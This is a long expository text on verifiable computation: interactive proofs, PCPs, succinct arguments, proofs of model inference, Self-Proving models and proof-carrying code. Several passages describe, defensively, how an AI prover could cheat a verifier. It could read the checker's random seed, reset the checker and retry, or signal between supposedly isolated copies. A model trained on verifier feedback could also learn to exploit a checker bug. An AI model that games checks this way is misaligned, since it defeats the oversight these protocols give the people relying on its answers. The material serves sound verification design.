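Most people who delegate a computation want the result of a program that runs in a reasonable time. A useful protocol for them should make verification much faster than running the program, without making the prover much slower than the program. Such protocols are called doubly efficient.

Suppose the delivery company has 1,024 customers and wants to know how many trios live within five minutes of one another. There are about 178 million trios to try. The input is a table A with a 1 for each pair of customers who live close together and a 0 for every other pair. Written in binary, each customer's number has ten digits, so A is a function of 20 digits, ten for each customer in the pair. A standard formula extends A to a polynomial that agrees with the table on 0s and 1s. The prover and verifier then run sum-check on

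A(X, Y) · A(Y, Z) · A(X, Z),

whose sum counts every trio six times, once for each order of its members. This takes 30 rounds, in which the prover sends 90 field elements and receives at most 30. At 16 bytes each, the conversation comes to less than two kilobytes. The verifier's work grows with the size of the table, which has about a million entries. Thaler compares this with using Freivalds' test to check the matrix products in a faster counting method. The prover would then have to send whole matrices, which for networks of a few million points can run to many terabytes.

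*Delegating Computation* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum, 2017) gives a doubly efficient protocol for a broad class of programs. The protocol represents the program as a circuit, a network of S simple operations arranged in d layers. The prover first makes a claim about the output. In each layer, sum-check turns a claim about that layer's values into a claim about the layer below, and after d layers the claim is about the input. The verifier has the input, so it can check this last claim itself without computing the layers in between.

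Leaving out constant factors, the costs of the three protocols are as follows:

| What the prover claims | Honest prover's work | Verifier's work | Field elements or bits sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of solutions to a formula of size S with n variables | S²·2^n | S | S |
| Number of trios among n customers | n³ | n² | log n |
| Output of a circuit with n inputs, size S and depth d | polynomial in S | n × a polynomial in d and log S | d × a power of log S |

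One run of the last protocol has a soundness error of at most 1/2, which the verifier can reduce by repeating the run. Only the honest prover has to be efficient. Soundness holds even against dishonest provers with unlimited computing power, so it does not weaken as AI models become more capable.

How much time the verifier saves depends on the depth of the circuit. Adding 1,024 numbers in pairs takes only 10 layers. A simulation in which each step needs the result of the previous one has at least as many layers as steps, so the verifier may save no time. The circuit also has to be regular enough to have a short description, because the verifier doesn't have time to read all its wiring. In practice, the prover's work is the bigger obstacle. Thaler writes that direct implementations of the early theory would have taken trillions of years even for very short computations. By 2023 much better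 systems existed, but general-purpose proofs still took somewhat heavy computation to produce.

### Questioning two provers separately

A verifier can establish even more by questioning two provers that cannot communicate. In the earlier example, the five drivers' conflicts form a cycle, so they can't be split into two shifts without putting a conflicting pair together. If a single prover claims to have a valid split but won't show the whole list, the verifier might ask about one conflicting pair. The prover can answer "morning" for one driver and "evening" for the other, whichever pair the verifier picks.

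With two provers, the verifier asks the first for the shifts of both drivers in a random conflicting pair, and asks the second for the shift of one of those drivers, chosen at random. The second prover is given only one name, so its answers amount to a fixed list of shifts. If the claim is false, any such list puts at least one conflicting pair on the same shift, and the verifier picks that pair with probability at least 1/5. The first prover must then either put both drivers on the same shift, which the verifier rejects at once, or contradict the list on at least one of them, which the verifier notices at least half the time. A false claim therefore fails each round with probability at least 1/10, and survives 100 rounds with probability at most about 1 in 38,000. If the second prover could learn which pair the first had been asked about, the two could pass every round.

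Asking for the whole list would be easier with five drivers, but two provers become useful when the list is too long for anyone to read. Babai, Fortnow and Lund, in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, proved that MIP, the class of problems with multi-prover proofs, equals NEXP. Problems in NEXP may have exponentially long witnesses, of which the verifier reads almost nothing. The provers encode the witness as a polynomial, so an error anywhere affects most of the polynomial's values.

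The extra power comes from isolating the provers from each other. A single prover can adapt each answer to the questions it has already heard, unlike a written table, whose answers are fixed. Babai and colleagues get the effect of a written table by having the verifier ask one prover all its questions and then repeat one of them, chosen at random, to the other. If the provers can talk during a round, they act as a single prover and the guarantee for NEXP is lost. They may talk between rounds, because the verifier picks fresh questions for each round.

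The definition of a multi-prover proof allows two copies of the same AI model to serve as the two provers. Soundness covers every pair of strategies, including identical ones and ones agreed in advance, so it doesn't matter that the copies had the same training. Unlike a simple comparison of the copies' answers, the proof's fixed test can catch a false claim even if both copies make the same mistake.

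Two copies run in sessions with separate inputs can satisfy the isolation condition, unless they share a memory, folder or tool through which one can leave a message for the other. Showing the second copy the first one's answer and asking whether it agrees also breaks the isolation. Even the timing of messages could carry information. Babai and colleagues exclude this by definition, and note that a verifier can achieve the same by fixing the message schedule in advance. If both copies run on a provider's servers, the delivery company can't check that they are isolated, so it would have to trust the provider or run the copies on machines it controls. Provers that argue against each other, as in debate, raise different questions.

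### Using an AI model as the prover

The verifier's questions must be unpredictable, whatever the size of the field. In the sum-check example, suppose the prover that claims a sum of 4 knows that the challenges will be 5 and 7. It sends 4X as before and has to defend the value 20, so it sends 59X + 31 as its second message. In the field of 101 elements, the values at 0 and 1 are 31 and 90, which add up to 20, and the value at 7 is 40, so every check passes. An AI agent could learn the challenges in advance if it can read the checker's random seed from a file, or if the checker uses the same seed every time.

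A prover that can restart the verifier has a similar advantage. Goldreich and colleagues analysed this for a protocol that proves two networks *are* isomorphic without revealing the renaming. In each round, the prover sends a shuffled copy, the verifier flips a coin to pick one of the two networks, and the prover has to show how the copy matches it. A cheating prover can prepare for only one outcome, so it has an even chance of passing each round. If it can reset the verifier to just before the coin flip, it can undo each failure and try again, passing each round after two tries on average. Twenty rounds would then take about 40 tries, instead of about a million attempts at the whole protocol.

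An agent that runs on the same machine as the checker might be able to do this by restoring a saved state, or by rerunning the check until it passes. With fresh challenges each time, a false claim in the 101-element example would need about 50 attempts to pass. In a field of 2^128 elements, even a billion attempts would almost certainly fail. But no field is large enough if the restarted verifier repeats its earlier challenges. The company should therefore generate the challenges on a machine the agent cannot read or reset, and count every attempt.

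Goldreich and colleagues used the same restarts to prove that the isomorphism protocol reveals nothing except that the claim is true. Anyone who can restart a verifier can produce a convincing record of a conversation without knowing the renaming. So a log that a supplier sends the company, showing that its model passed every challenge, may prove nothing. Babai and Moran point out that the verifier must toss the coins itself, which makes it hard for third parties to accept the outcome. They suggest relying on a trusted coin tosser or a committee with at least one trustworthy member.

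The task also needs a formal description. At the end of sum-check, the verifier has to compute g(5, 7), even though the original question concerned only 0s and 1s. The verifier can do this with a formula for fuel costs, but arithmetisation fails when part of the computation is a person's judgment. A manager can say whether a plan looks good with the extra van (1) or without it (0), but cannot judge a plan in which that variable equals 5.

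## Probabilistically checkable proofs: reading only a few places

A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a written proof in a format that a verifier can test by reading a few randomly chosen places. Because the prover has to finish the whole proof before the verifier reads any of it, the verifier gets the benefit of two isolated provers without having to keep provers apart.

### Why sampling ordinary text fails

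Sampling an ordinary argument has the same weakness as sampling the requirements of a conference schedule. Suppose an AI model gives a 1,000-step argument for its advice about leasing vans, and one step is wrong. A reader who checks 20 steps at random will find the error about 2% of the time. Yet that error could make the conclusion false, for example if the step wrongly assumes that the lease includes insurance.

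Suppose the model had to write its argument in a format where any false conclusion forces at least 10% of the places to be wrong. A checker who read 20 places at random would then find an error with probability at least 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%, and one who read 44 would find an error at least 99% of the time. These probabilities don't depend on whether the argument has a thousand steps or a million.

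### The PCP theorem

The PCP theorem shows that a format like this exists for every claim that has an NP witness. In symbols,

NP = PCP(log n, 1).

Here n is the length of the claim x. The verifier V flips at most a constant times log n coins, uses them to choose a fixed number of places in the proof π, and reads one bit at each. For any set L in NP, there is a verifier V with two properties:

- **Completeness:** if x ∈ L, there is a proof π that V accepts with probability 1.
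- **Soundness:** if x ∉ L, V accepts every π with probability at most 1/2.

The tutorial notes *Limits of Approximation Algorithms* (2010) explain that the limit on coin flips also limits the length of the proof. With c·log₂ n flips, there are only n^c possible outcomes, and the verifier reads a fixed number of places for each. It never reads any other part of the proof, so the proof needs only polynomially many bits.

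*A PCP Characterization of NP with Optimal Amortized Query Complexity* gives a folklore estimate that the verifier in the original construction reads at most 10,000 bits. Harsha and Sudan reduced this to 16 bits, with a soundness error just above 1/2 and a proof of roughly n³ bits for a logical formula of size n. Twenty independent runs of their verifier read 320 bits and reduce the soundness error to about one in a million.

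*On the Work of Madhu Sudan* points out that a polynomial-time procedure can turn an ordinary witness into a PCP. An AI model that has found a witness therefore needs only computing time, and no further insight, to write the PCP.

*The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2007) gives a proof that shows how a single error can spread. Suppose a model claims that a company's drivers can be split into three shifts without putting any conflicting pair together. If the claim is false and there are 1,000 conflicting pairs, the best split may put only one of those pairs on the same shift. A verifier that compares the shifts of one random conflicting pair would catch the error with probability 1/1,000. Dinur repeatedly rewrites the list of constraints so that the smallest possible fraction of violated constraints doubles each time, until it reaches a fixed constant. Roughly, each new variable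 records one driver's shift along with the shifts of everyone a few conflicts away, so a single clash shows up in many comparisons. Each rewrite lengthens the list by a constant factor, and the number of rewrites grows only with the logarithm of the number of constraints.

### How a code spreads one error

An error-correcting code turns messages that differ slightly into strings that differ in many places. The Hadamard code does this for a message u of k bits by writing a table with one entry for each of the 2^k ways to select some of the bits. The entry is 1 if the selection contains an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. Here are the tables for two messages of three bits, where 011, for example, selects the second and third bits:

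| Message | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The messages differ in one bit, but their tables differ in four of the eight entries. The tables of any two different messages differ in exactly half of their entries, by the same reasoning as in Freivalds' test.

A dishonest prover could write a table that doesn't encode any message. To catch this, the verifier can use the linearity test of Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld. It picks two selections r and s at random, reads three entries of the table f, and checks that

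f(r) + f(s) = f(r + s),

with 1 + 1 = 0 throughout. A genuine table always passes. If the prover flips the entry for 110 in the first table above, 18 of the 64 possible choices of r and s expose the change. In general, if a table differs from every genuine table in at least a fraction δ of its entries, the test fails with probability at least δ. Twenty tests therefore catch a table that is at least 10% wrong with probability at least 88%.

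A table with only a few wrong entries will probably pass, so the verifier needs a way to recover correct values despite the errors. To find the value at r, it picks a random s and computes f(r + s) + f(s). If 1% of the entries are wrong, the result is right at least 98% of the time, even if the prover deliberately corrupted the entry for r. The same method works for adding two numbers with an unreliable adder.

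So far, the verifier knows only that the table encodes some message u, which may not be a valid witness. Suppose the requirements on the witness are equations such as u₁·u₂ + u₃ = 1. The prover adds a second table, which encodes all the products of two bits of u, and the verifier uses a few more reads to check that the two tables match. It then adds up a random selection of the equations to get a single equation, and looks up the left-hand side in the second table. If u violates even one of the original equations, the combined equation fails half the time. If one requirement in 1,000 is broken, a single lookup now exposes it about half the time, instead of one time in 1,000.

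The drawback is length, since a witness of only 20 bits needs a second table with 2^400 entries. *Logical strength of complexity theory and a formalization of the PCP theorem* (2014) calls the result the exponential PCP theorem, because the verifier reads a constant number of bits from an exponentially long proof. The original proof of the full theorem reduced what the verifier is given to polynomial length by encoding the witness as a polynomial, much as in sum-check, and using the Hadamard code only for very small pieces.

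### Inputs too long to read

A PCP verifier reads only a few bits of the proof, but it reads the whole claim. If the claim is about a huge file, reading all of it may be impractical. A verifier that reads only part of the file can't distinguish a correct file from one with a single changed letter, so it can only give a weaker guarantee.

Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson defined such a guarantee in 2013 for interactive proofs of proximity. The verifier accepts a correct input when the prover is honest. If an input differs from every correct input in at least a fraction ε of its places, the verifier rejects it with high probability, whatever the prover does. The guarantee doesn't cover wrong inputs that are closer than that to a correct one.

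For example, suppose a prover claims that a file of a million letters consists of two palindromes, one after the other. Without help, a verifier needs on the order of 1,000 reads to test this. If the prover says where the first palindrome ends, the verifier can pick 20 letters at random and compare each with the letter in the mirrored position. Suppose at least 10% of the letters would have to change to make the claim true. Changing one letter repairs a mismatched pair, so at least 20% of the letters must be in mismatched pairs. The probability that all 20 comparisons miss the mismatched pairs is then at most 0.8^20, or about 1%.

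This kind of guarantee is useful for delivery records, where a few wrong entries may not affect any decision. It is of little use for a lease, because adding the word "not" changes only a few letters but can reverse the meaning of a clause.

### From a long proof to a short message

PCPs save the verifier the most work when the claim is short and the witness is long. For example, the claim might be that a program outputs 42 after a trillion steps, and the witness might be a log of the run. But somebody has to store the PCP, which is longer than the log. If the company leaves it with the AI model and requests one entry at a time, the model could invent entries to fit the requests.

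In 1992, Joe Kilian solved this problem with a hash function, a program that turns data of any length into a short string, typically of 32 bytes. The hash function must make it infeasible to find a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same output. The protocol has four steps:

1. The prover hashes the entries of the PCP in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash remains. It sends this hash, called the root.
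2. The verifier flips coins to choose which places to read, and sends its choice.
3. The prover returns the entries at those places, each with the neighbouring hashes on its path to the root.
4. The verifier recomputes the root from each entry, checks that it matches, and runs the PCP test.

The prover can't change an entry after seeing the questions unless it finds a hash collision. In a PCP with a billion entries, the path from an entry to the root contains about 30 hashes, or just under a kilobyte. The prover would have to send about 300 kilobytes for the verifier to read 320 entries.

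Silvio Micali removed the need for a conversation in *Computationally Sound Proofs*. The prover works out the questions itself by hashing the root, so the proof is a single message that anyone can check. A supplier could give the delivery company a proof that also convinces the company's auditor, which a log of an interactive proof can't do. Micali concluded that every computation has a short certificate of its correctness.

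The prover can now retry in private. If the questions expose a false proof, the prover can change a bit elsewhere in the proof, which changes the root and therefore the questions. At a soundness error of one in a million, it would need about a million attempts to succeed, and the company has no way to count them. The error must therefore be so small that the prover is very unlikely to succeed in any feasible number of attempts. In *Barriers for Succinct Arguments in the Random Oracle Model*, Chiesa and Yogev measure this in bits of security. With s bits, a prover that evaluates the hash function 2^s times still succeeds with probability at most 2^−s. This analysis treats the hash function as perfectly random, though no real hash function is.

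### Soundness against bounded provers

A PCP is sound against every prover once its entries are fixed. Kilian's and Micali's protocols are arguments, which are sound only against provers that cannot find hash collisions. Collisions must exist because there are more possible inputs than 32-byte outputs, and a prover with unlimited computing power could find them. It could then give different values for the same entry depending on what the verifier asks. Unlike the soundness of sum-check, this computational soundness can weaken as provers become more capable.

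The difference matters when the prover is an AI model that can do cryptanalysis. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had taken about 60 hours to reduce the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, from 2^64 to 2^38, and had sped up attacks on two hash functions by less than tenfold. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of cryptographers found that Anthropic's later quantum attack on structured lattices falls far short of breaking the current US encryption standards, but expected the attack to improve. None of these results breaks a hash tree, but they show that an estimate of what a prover cannot do may soon be out of date.

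Some of the fastest argument systems also relied on unproved conjectures about Reed–Solomon codes, which encode a message as the values of a polynomial. Assuming these conjectures, designers could claim the same security with fewer reads. Crites and Stewart (2025) proved several of them false in *On Reed–Solomon Proximity Gaps Conjectures*, so the affected systems need more reads or a new security analysis. Arnon, Boneh and Fenzi (2026) review the remaining questions in *Open Problems in List Decoding and Correlated Agreement*, and the Ethereum Foundation has offered a prize for resolving them.

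### Proving which model produced an answer

A run of a language model is a long but fixed sequence of arithmetic operations, so a provider can prove that it carried them out. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that training produced. For each prompt, it returns the output and a proof that the committed model produces that output. In zero-knowledge machine learning, the proof also keeps the weights secret.

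Proving has become much faster but is still slow. Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, proved a run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, in under 25 seconds. They report that this is about 185 and 279 times faster than two earlier systems. Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, note that the run covered only a single token, which is a word or part of a word. Their own system uses sum-check and proves whole answers, at about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. At the slower rate, a 400-token answer would take almost five minutes to prove. Verification takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds. They reached 1,855 tokens a minute by dividing the proving work among several machines.

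Adding processor threads to one machine helps less. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) found that this barely shortens proving time in existing systems, and described the overhead as prohibitive. Proofs for larger models may suit occasional audits better than everyday use. *zkLLMPoT* (2026), which concerns proofs of training, estimates that proving a 512-token test takes 15.7 seconds for a model with 125 million parameters and 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Some of these times are interpolated from smaller measurements, and none include the initial commitment to the weights, which takes about two minutes per billion parameters.

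A faster method samples the computation directly, without an error-spreading code. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the prover puts every intermediate value of the run into a hash tree. The verifier starts at a random output value and follows a random path back to the input, recomputing each value along the way. Recomputing just one random value would often miss a substituted model, because the differences tend to appear only in the later layers. Proving takes milliseconds instead of minutes, but no theorem guarantees that a false output makes many paths fail. The evidence is that the test detected every substituted model with very different behaviour, as well as several kinds of forged record.

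A proof of inference doesn't show that the output is true, so it is most useful when someone has already examined the model. For example, a provider could show auditors an unbiased model and serve customers a biased one. Proofs tied to the audited weights would expose the switch.

### What an encoding for prose would need

Nobody appears to have built an error-spreading encoding for natural-language reasoning. If a model has to restate each fact in 50 places, a reader who samples the text will probably notice any contradiction, but looking for contradictions won't reveal a false claim repeated in all 50 places, such as that the lease includes insurance. A PCP avoids this problem because its checks also compare the proof with the published equations.

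An encoding for prose would first need small checks with definite answers. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) instead treats the link between two natural-language claims as a probability. In its example, Sarah puts on running shoes and stretches as the sun sets, and a model might give a probability of 0.85 that she is going for an evening run. If each step of an honest 20-step argument passed its check independently with probability 0.85, all 20 checks would pass only about 4% of the time. A verifier could tolerate some failures, but then it would miss a single decisive error among 1,000 steps.

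The encoding would also have to make a false conclusion cause many failed checks, even when the prover words its argument to avoid them. Ordinary arguments do not have this property. *Debate update*, which draws on debates between people, describes dishonest arguments in which almost any step a judge checks is correct and nothing obvious distinguishes them from honest ones.

Finally, the verifier would have to evaluate the encoded checks. The Hadamard code spreads errors by mixing many parts of the witness into each entry. For prose, a mixed entry might record whether an odd number of 500 claims are false. The verifier can compute the correct total for a formula from the published equations, but for the advice about vans, a person would have to judge all 500 claims, which is the work that sampling was supposed to avoid. Encoding only the formal part of a computation and leaving the human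 judgments outside it can avoid this problem if a few wrong judgments would not change the result.

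## Models that prove their answers to a fixed verifier

A model that has learned to give correct answers may still be unable to prove them. One remedy is to train the model to prove its answers to a human-written verifier that stays unchanged. Zhang and colleagues note that machine-learning researchers have mostly used verifiers to train models. This remedy also uses the verifier to check each answer the trained model gives.

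### What a Self-Proving model guarantees

Amit and colleagues call a model that can prove its own answers Self-Proving. Their definition starts with a verifier V that has soundness error s for some task, and a distribution μ that describes which inputs users tend to send. The model P receives an input x drawn from μ, outputs an answer y, and then responds to V's questions about y. The model's verifiability is

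Pr[V accepts y after questioning P],

where the probability covers the choice of x and the random choices of both the model and the verifier. If this is at least β, the model is β-Self-Proving.

V's soundness holds for every input and every prover, but the model's success at proving is only an average over the input distribution μ. If users start sending harder questions, V may reject more of the model's answers, but the chance that V accepts any particular wrong answer stays at or below s.

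High verifiability also implies high accuracy. Wrong answers that V accepts make up at most a fraction s of all answers, so a β-Self-Proving model is right with probability at least β − s. The delivery company could therefore get a lower bound on a model's accuracy by counting how often V accepts, without knowing any of the correct answers.

The company might be satisfied with a route plan that burns at most 1% more fuel than the best one. Amit and colleagues extend the definition to allow such approximate answers. V must accept every exactly correct answer from an honest prover and must reject, with high probability, every answer whose error exceeds a chosen threshold. It may accept or reject answers in between.

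### Training the prover

Transcript Learning, the first of two training methods, requires conversations that V accepted. Each contains an input, the correct answer, and the messages V exchanged with an honest prover. A developer can collect these before training if an efficient honest prover exists, as it does for doubly efficient protocols.

The model then learns to predict the honest prover's side of the conversation, one token at a time. Write αₛ for the probability that the model gives to the correct token at position s, given everything before it. The product p of all the αₛ is the probability that the model reproduces the honest prover's messages exactly. Each training step changes the model's parameters θ by

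θ ← θ + λ · p · Σₛ ∇ log αₛ,

where λ is a small step size and ∇ gives the direction in which a quantity rises fastest. On average, this step raises the model's agreement with the honest prover, which can never exceed its verifiability. It may be lower, because V can accept other proofs. For example, 4 and −5 prove that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198, but so do −7 and 9.

Amit and colleagues prove that this training works under certain assumptions. The agreement must be a concave function of the parameters, so that training can't get stuck on a lower peak. Some parameter vector of length less than B must achieve agreement of at least 1 − ε/2, and L must limit how sharply the model's token scores change with the parameters. If the prover sends at most C tokens, then the expected verifiability is at least 1 − ε after

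N ≥ 4 · C² · B² · L² / ε²

steps. By this bound, a proof half as long needs a quarter of the training. Large neural networks generally don't satisfy the concavity assumption, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the method will work on a transformer.

The second method, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback, needs no honest prover. The developer has the model answer sample questions, runs V on each answer, and trains it only on the conversations that V accepted. V takes almost no effort to consult, unlike a human rater, but it accepts or rejects the whole conversation without identifying which message went wrong. A model that never passes has nothing to learn from, so Amit and colleagues first use Transcript Learning to get it passing some of the time. They prove that the average update points in the direction that raises verifiability fastest, but leave open whether training converges.

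V's soundness guarantee holds even for a model trained to get its answers accepted by V. But the guarantee applies to the analysed algorithm, while reinforcement learning rewards whatever the running program accepts. If that program had a bug like the one in LEDA's early pairing checker, the model could learn to exploit it.

Either method can also use annotated transcripts, in which the developer inserts intermediate steps before each proof during training. Honest provers keep their messages short, but it may be easier for a model to write out some working first. When the model is used, a simple program removes this working before the message reaches V, so mistakes in it do no harm if the final proof is valid.

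### The greatest common divisor experiment

Amit and colleagues tested these methods on greatest common divisors, where V takes the two multipliers as its witness and has zero soundness error. They trained a small transformer with 6.3 million parameters from scratch on pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10,000. The numbers were drawn log-uniformly, so one below 100 was about as likely as one above it. The model read and wrote numbers in base 210. The working in the annotated version came from the extended Euclidean algorithm, and for 252 and 198 it would include the quotients 1, 3, 1 and 2.

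The team then tested each model on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training method | Correct answer | Correct answer with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Transcript Learning | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| Transcript Learning, then verifier feedback | 98.9% | 78.3% |
| Annotated Transcript Learning | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The reinforcement learning run started from a weaker model that proved about 40% of its answers, and verifier feedback nearly doubled that rate. This run took four million training steps and over a month on one graphics processor, while the runs with annotated transcripts each took 100,000 steps, or about 75 minutes. The annotated transcripts gave the best results even though they were longer and the convergence bound grows with transcript length.

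The annotations included only the first few steps of Euclid's algorithm, up to a fixed cutoff. A model that had learned only to copy those steps could prove its answer only for pairs that need no more steps than the cutoff. The team estimated the share of such pairs from a sample of 100,000, and every model proved its answer for a larger share.

Across 68 bases, models also proved slightly more answers when the base had more distinct prime factors. How often a model can prove its answers may therefore depend on an incidental choice of notation, which doesn't affect V's soundness.

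The experiment is a modest test of the idea. An ordinary program can compute both the divisor and the multipliers in a few steps. V sends no challenges, so the results don't show whether a trained model can handle random ones. The method also needs a separate model for each task, although the general-purpose models in Shu and colleagues' benchmark could already carry out many proofs.

### Correct answers without proofs

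After plain Transcript Learning, the model was right 98.8% of the time but could prove only 60.3% of its answers, probably because the answer is easier to guess than the proof. The last digit of a number in base 210 shows whether 2, 3, 5 or 7 divides it, which is often enough to work out the greatest common divisor, but the multipliers in the proof depend on every digit. If 198 changes to 199, for example, the multipliers 4 and −5 no longer work, and the model needs a pair such as −15 and 19. If it returns −15 and 18 instead, the proof fails completely. Completeness doesn't cover this case, because it applies only to an honest prover, not to one that is almost honest.

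These failures are safe, because V never accepts a wrong divisor, but they make V reject many correct answers. At the rates in the table, V would accept 603 of 1,000 answers, all of them correct, and reject 397, of which about 385 (97%) would also be correct. The user would be tempted to use the rejected answers anyway, but would then be relying on the model's average accuracy again. After annotated training, V would reject only 40 answers, of which about 26 would be correct.

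A user can also ask the model to try again, which adds no risk of accepting a wrong answer here because the soundness error is zero. But retrying may not help, because a success rate of 60.3% could mean that the model has a 60.3% chance on every question, or that it always proves some answers and never proves others. And if the vans have to leave at six in the morning, a rejected route plan still leaves the company without a plan.

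### Certifying an average

Suppose the company wants to predict which deliveries will be late. No witness can prove such a prediction today, but the company could ask for evidence that the predictor is accurate on average. The cryptographic proofs described earlier would not provide that evidence, because a provider can run its training program exactly as promised on poor data and still produce an inaccurate predictor.

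*Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAC verification, a framework for this problem named after "probably approximately correct" learning. An unknown distribution D produces labelled examples, such as past deliveries marked late or on time. The error of a rule h is the probability that it gives the wrong label, and opt is the lowest error of any rule in a chosen class. The verifier draws some examples of its own, exchanges messages with the prover, and either rejects or outputs a rule.

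- **Completeness:** with an honest prover, the verifier outputs a rule with error at most opt + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- **Soundness:** whatever the prover does, the verifier either rejects or outputs a rule with error at most opt + ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The aim is for the verifier to need much less data than it would need to learn a good rule on its own. This is easy if some rule in the class is known to be perfect, because the prover can send its rule and the verifier can test it on fresh examples. About 740 past deliveries are enough to estimate the error rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence, however complicated the class is. The number of examples needed to learn a rule, by contrast, grows with the class's VC dimension d, the largest number of inputs that rules in the class can label in every possible way. *Interactive proofs for verifying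 (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) makes the more general point that an interactive proof is trivial whenever the verifier can recognise a valid solution on its own.

Usually no rule in the class is perfect. If the provider's rule is wrong 15% of the time, it could be the best in the class, or another rule could be much better. The verifier can measure this error rate itself, but it needs help to establish that no other rule does much better.

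For simple rules, the provider's help can be a single number. Suppose every rule in the class predicts that a delivery will be late if its distance is at least some cutoff. The provider suggests a cutoff of 8 km. The company finds that 10% of all deliveries were under 8 km but late, and another 10% were 8 km or more but on time. Any rule with a higher cutoff gets the whole first group wrong, and any rule with a lower cutoff gets the whole second group wrong, so no rule has an error below 10%. The 8 km rule gets both groups wrong, so its error is 20%, at most twice the minimum. Goldwasser and colleagues call this kind of evidence a certificate of loss, and they also study guarantees that a rule's error is at most some multiple of the lowest error.

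"Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning" proves that, for a class with many thresholds, a single message from the prover reduces the data the verifier needs by roughly a quadratic factor, compared with estimating the lowest error unaided. Ignoring constants, that could mean 1,000 examples instead of a million. In another of the paper's protocols, the prover has to choose inputs and ask for their labels, while the verifier needs only random examples. But the paper also constructs a class for which verifying takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor, so outsourcing the learning would save a company almost no data.

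### Later results on PAC verification

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) describes a general way to save data. The prover sends its rule along with a full description D′ of the distribution it claims to have seen. The verifier uses its own examples to test whether any rule in the class would have a noticeably different error under D than under D′. If none would, the verifier can compute the lowest error under D′ without drawing more examples.

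One application is to rules that predict "late" when a number falls within any of k intervals. The verifier needs about √k/ε² examples, which is the best possible, while earlier work needed √k/ε^2.5. For k = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, verification takes 10,000 examples and learning takes about two million. Bun and colleagues also give a protocol for rules built from k rectangles in several dimensions. Its number of examples grows as k^(6/7) times a power of log k, so the verifier needs fewer examples than a learner only when k is very large. Their analysis limits only the verifier's data, not the length of the messages, and assumes that the honest prover knows D exactly.

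Mutreja and Shafer proved that a verifier that assumes nothing about D needs at least about √d/ε² examples. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) gives a verifier that needs only about 1/ε examples when every input has a fixed label and the honest prover may have unlimited computing power.

### What an average leaves open

Suppose the company accepts a predictor with a certified error of at most 5%. The predictor could be wrong every time in a district that receives 4% of the deliveries, and the certificate would still be valid. The dispatcher couldn't tell from an individual prediction that it was wrong. If the company expands its service there, the distribution changes and the certificate no longer applies. Someone who can choose the inputs could also pick only those the predictor gets wrong.

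A Self-Proving model could fail just as unevenly, for example by never producing an accepted proof for one district. But the company would see each rejection, and any answer V accepted would have the same soundness guarantee as in every other district. This approach works only for tasks with checkable proofs, whereas PAC verification can cover forecasts because it relies on past outcomes.

### Who can write the verifier

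*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) notes that Self-Proving models and PAC verification both depend on hand-crafted verifiers. For a Self-Proving model, someone has to define the correct answers, write an algorithm that checks them and prove a bound on the algorithm's soundness error. For PAC verification, someone has to choose the class of rules, decide how to measure error and design a protocol for that class.

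However, PAC verification does not need a formula for the correct labels, so people could supply the labels themselves. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that developers might one day use interactive proofs to show that an AI design fits human wishes without specifying those wishes formally. Their example of a system that violates human wishes is one that finds a cure for cancer by inducing tumours in millions of people. A certificate that covered only average behaviour could fail to rule out such a disaster if it were rare enough.

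The company cannot write the verifier V for the advice about vans, because it has no definition of a correct answer. A PAC verifier would need many past pieces of advice, each labelled good or bad by someone able to judge it.

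## Proof-carrying code: programs that arrive with a safety proof

A witness proves that a single answer is correct, so a company that runs a route planner every morning needs a new witness each day. Proof-carrying code attaches a proof to the program itself, and this proof covers every run, so the company has to check it only once. But the proof usually establishes only that the program is safe to run, which is much weaker than proving that its answers are correct.

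Necula and Lee developed the method for operating systems in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). Some programs run much faster inside the kernel, the core of the operating system, but a faulty program there can corrupt everything else on the machine. The usual defences were to interpret the program one instruction at a time or to insert checks into it, and both slow down every run. A kernel could instead accept only programs signed by a trusted developer, but a signature shows only where a program came from, so a signed program could still be unsafe.

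### The protocol

Necula and Lee call the untrusted party the code producer and the party that will run the program the code consumer.

1. The consumer publishes a safety policy.
2. The producer writes the program in machine code, works out the condition under which it obeys the policy, and proves that condition. It sends the code and the proof.
3. The consumer computes the condition again from the code it received.
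4. The consumer checks that the proof is a valid proof of this condition. If it is, the consumer can run the code any number of times without further checks.

The third step is essential because a producer who could supply the condition as well as the proof might send a hostile program with a valid proof that 1 + 1 = 2, or with the proof for some other, harmless program. Because the consumer derives the condition from the instructions it is about to run, only a proof about those instructions will pass. It doesn't matter who wrote the program or how they found the proof, so an AI model could have done both.

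The safety policy has three parts:

- **The verification-condition generator** is a procedure that turns a program into a logical formula, the condition that the producer has to prove.
- **The axioms** are the rules of logic and arithmetic that the proof may use.
- **The precondition** describes what the consumer guarantees about the computer's registers and memory when it starts the program.

A policy can also include a postcondition, which must hold when the program ends. For example, it might require the program to release any lock it has taken.

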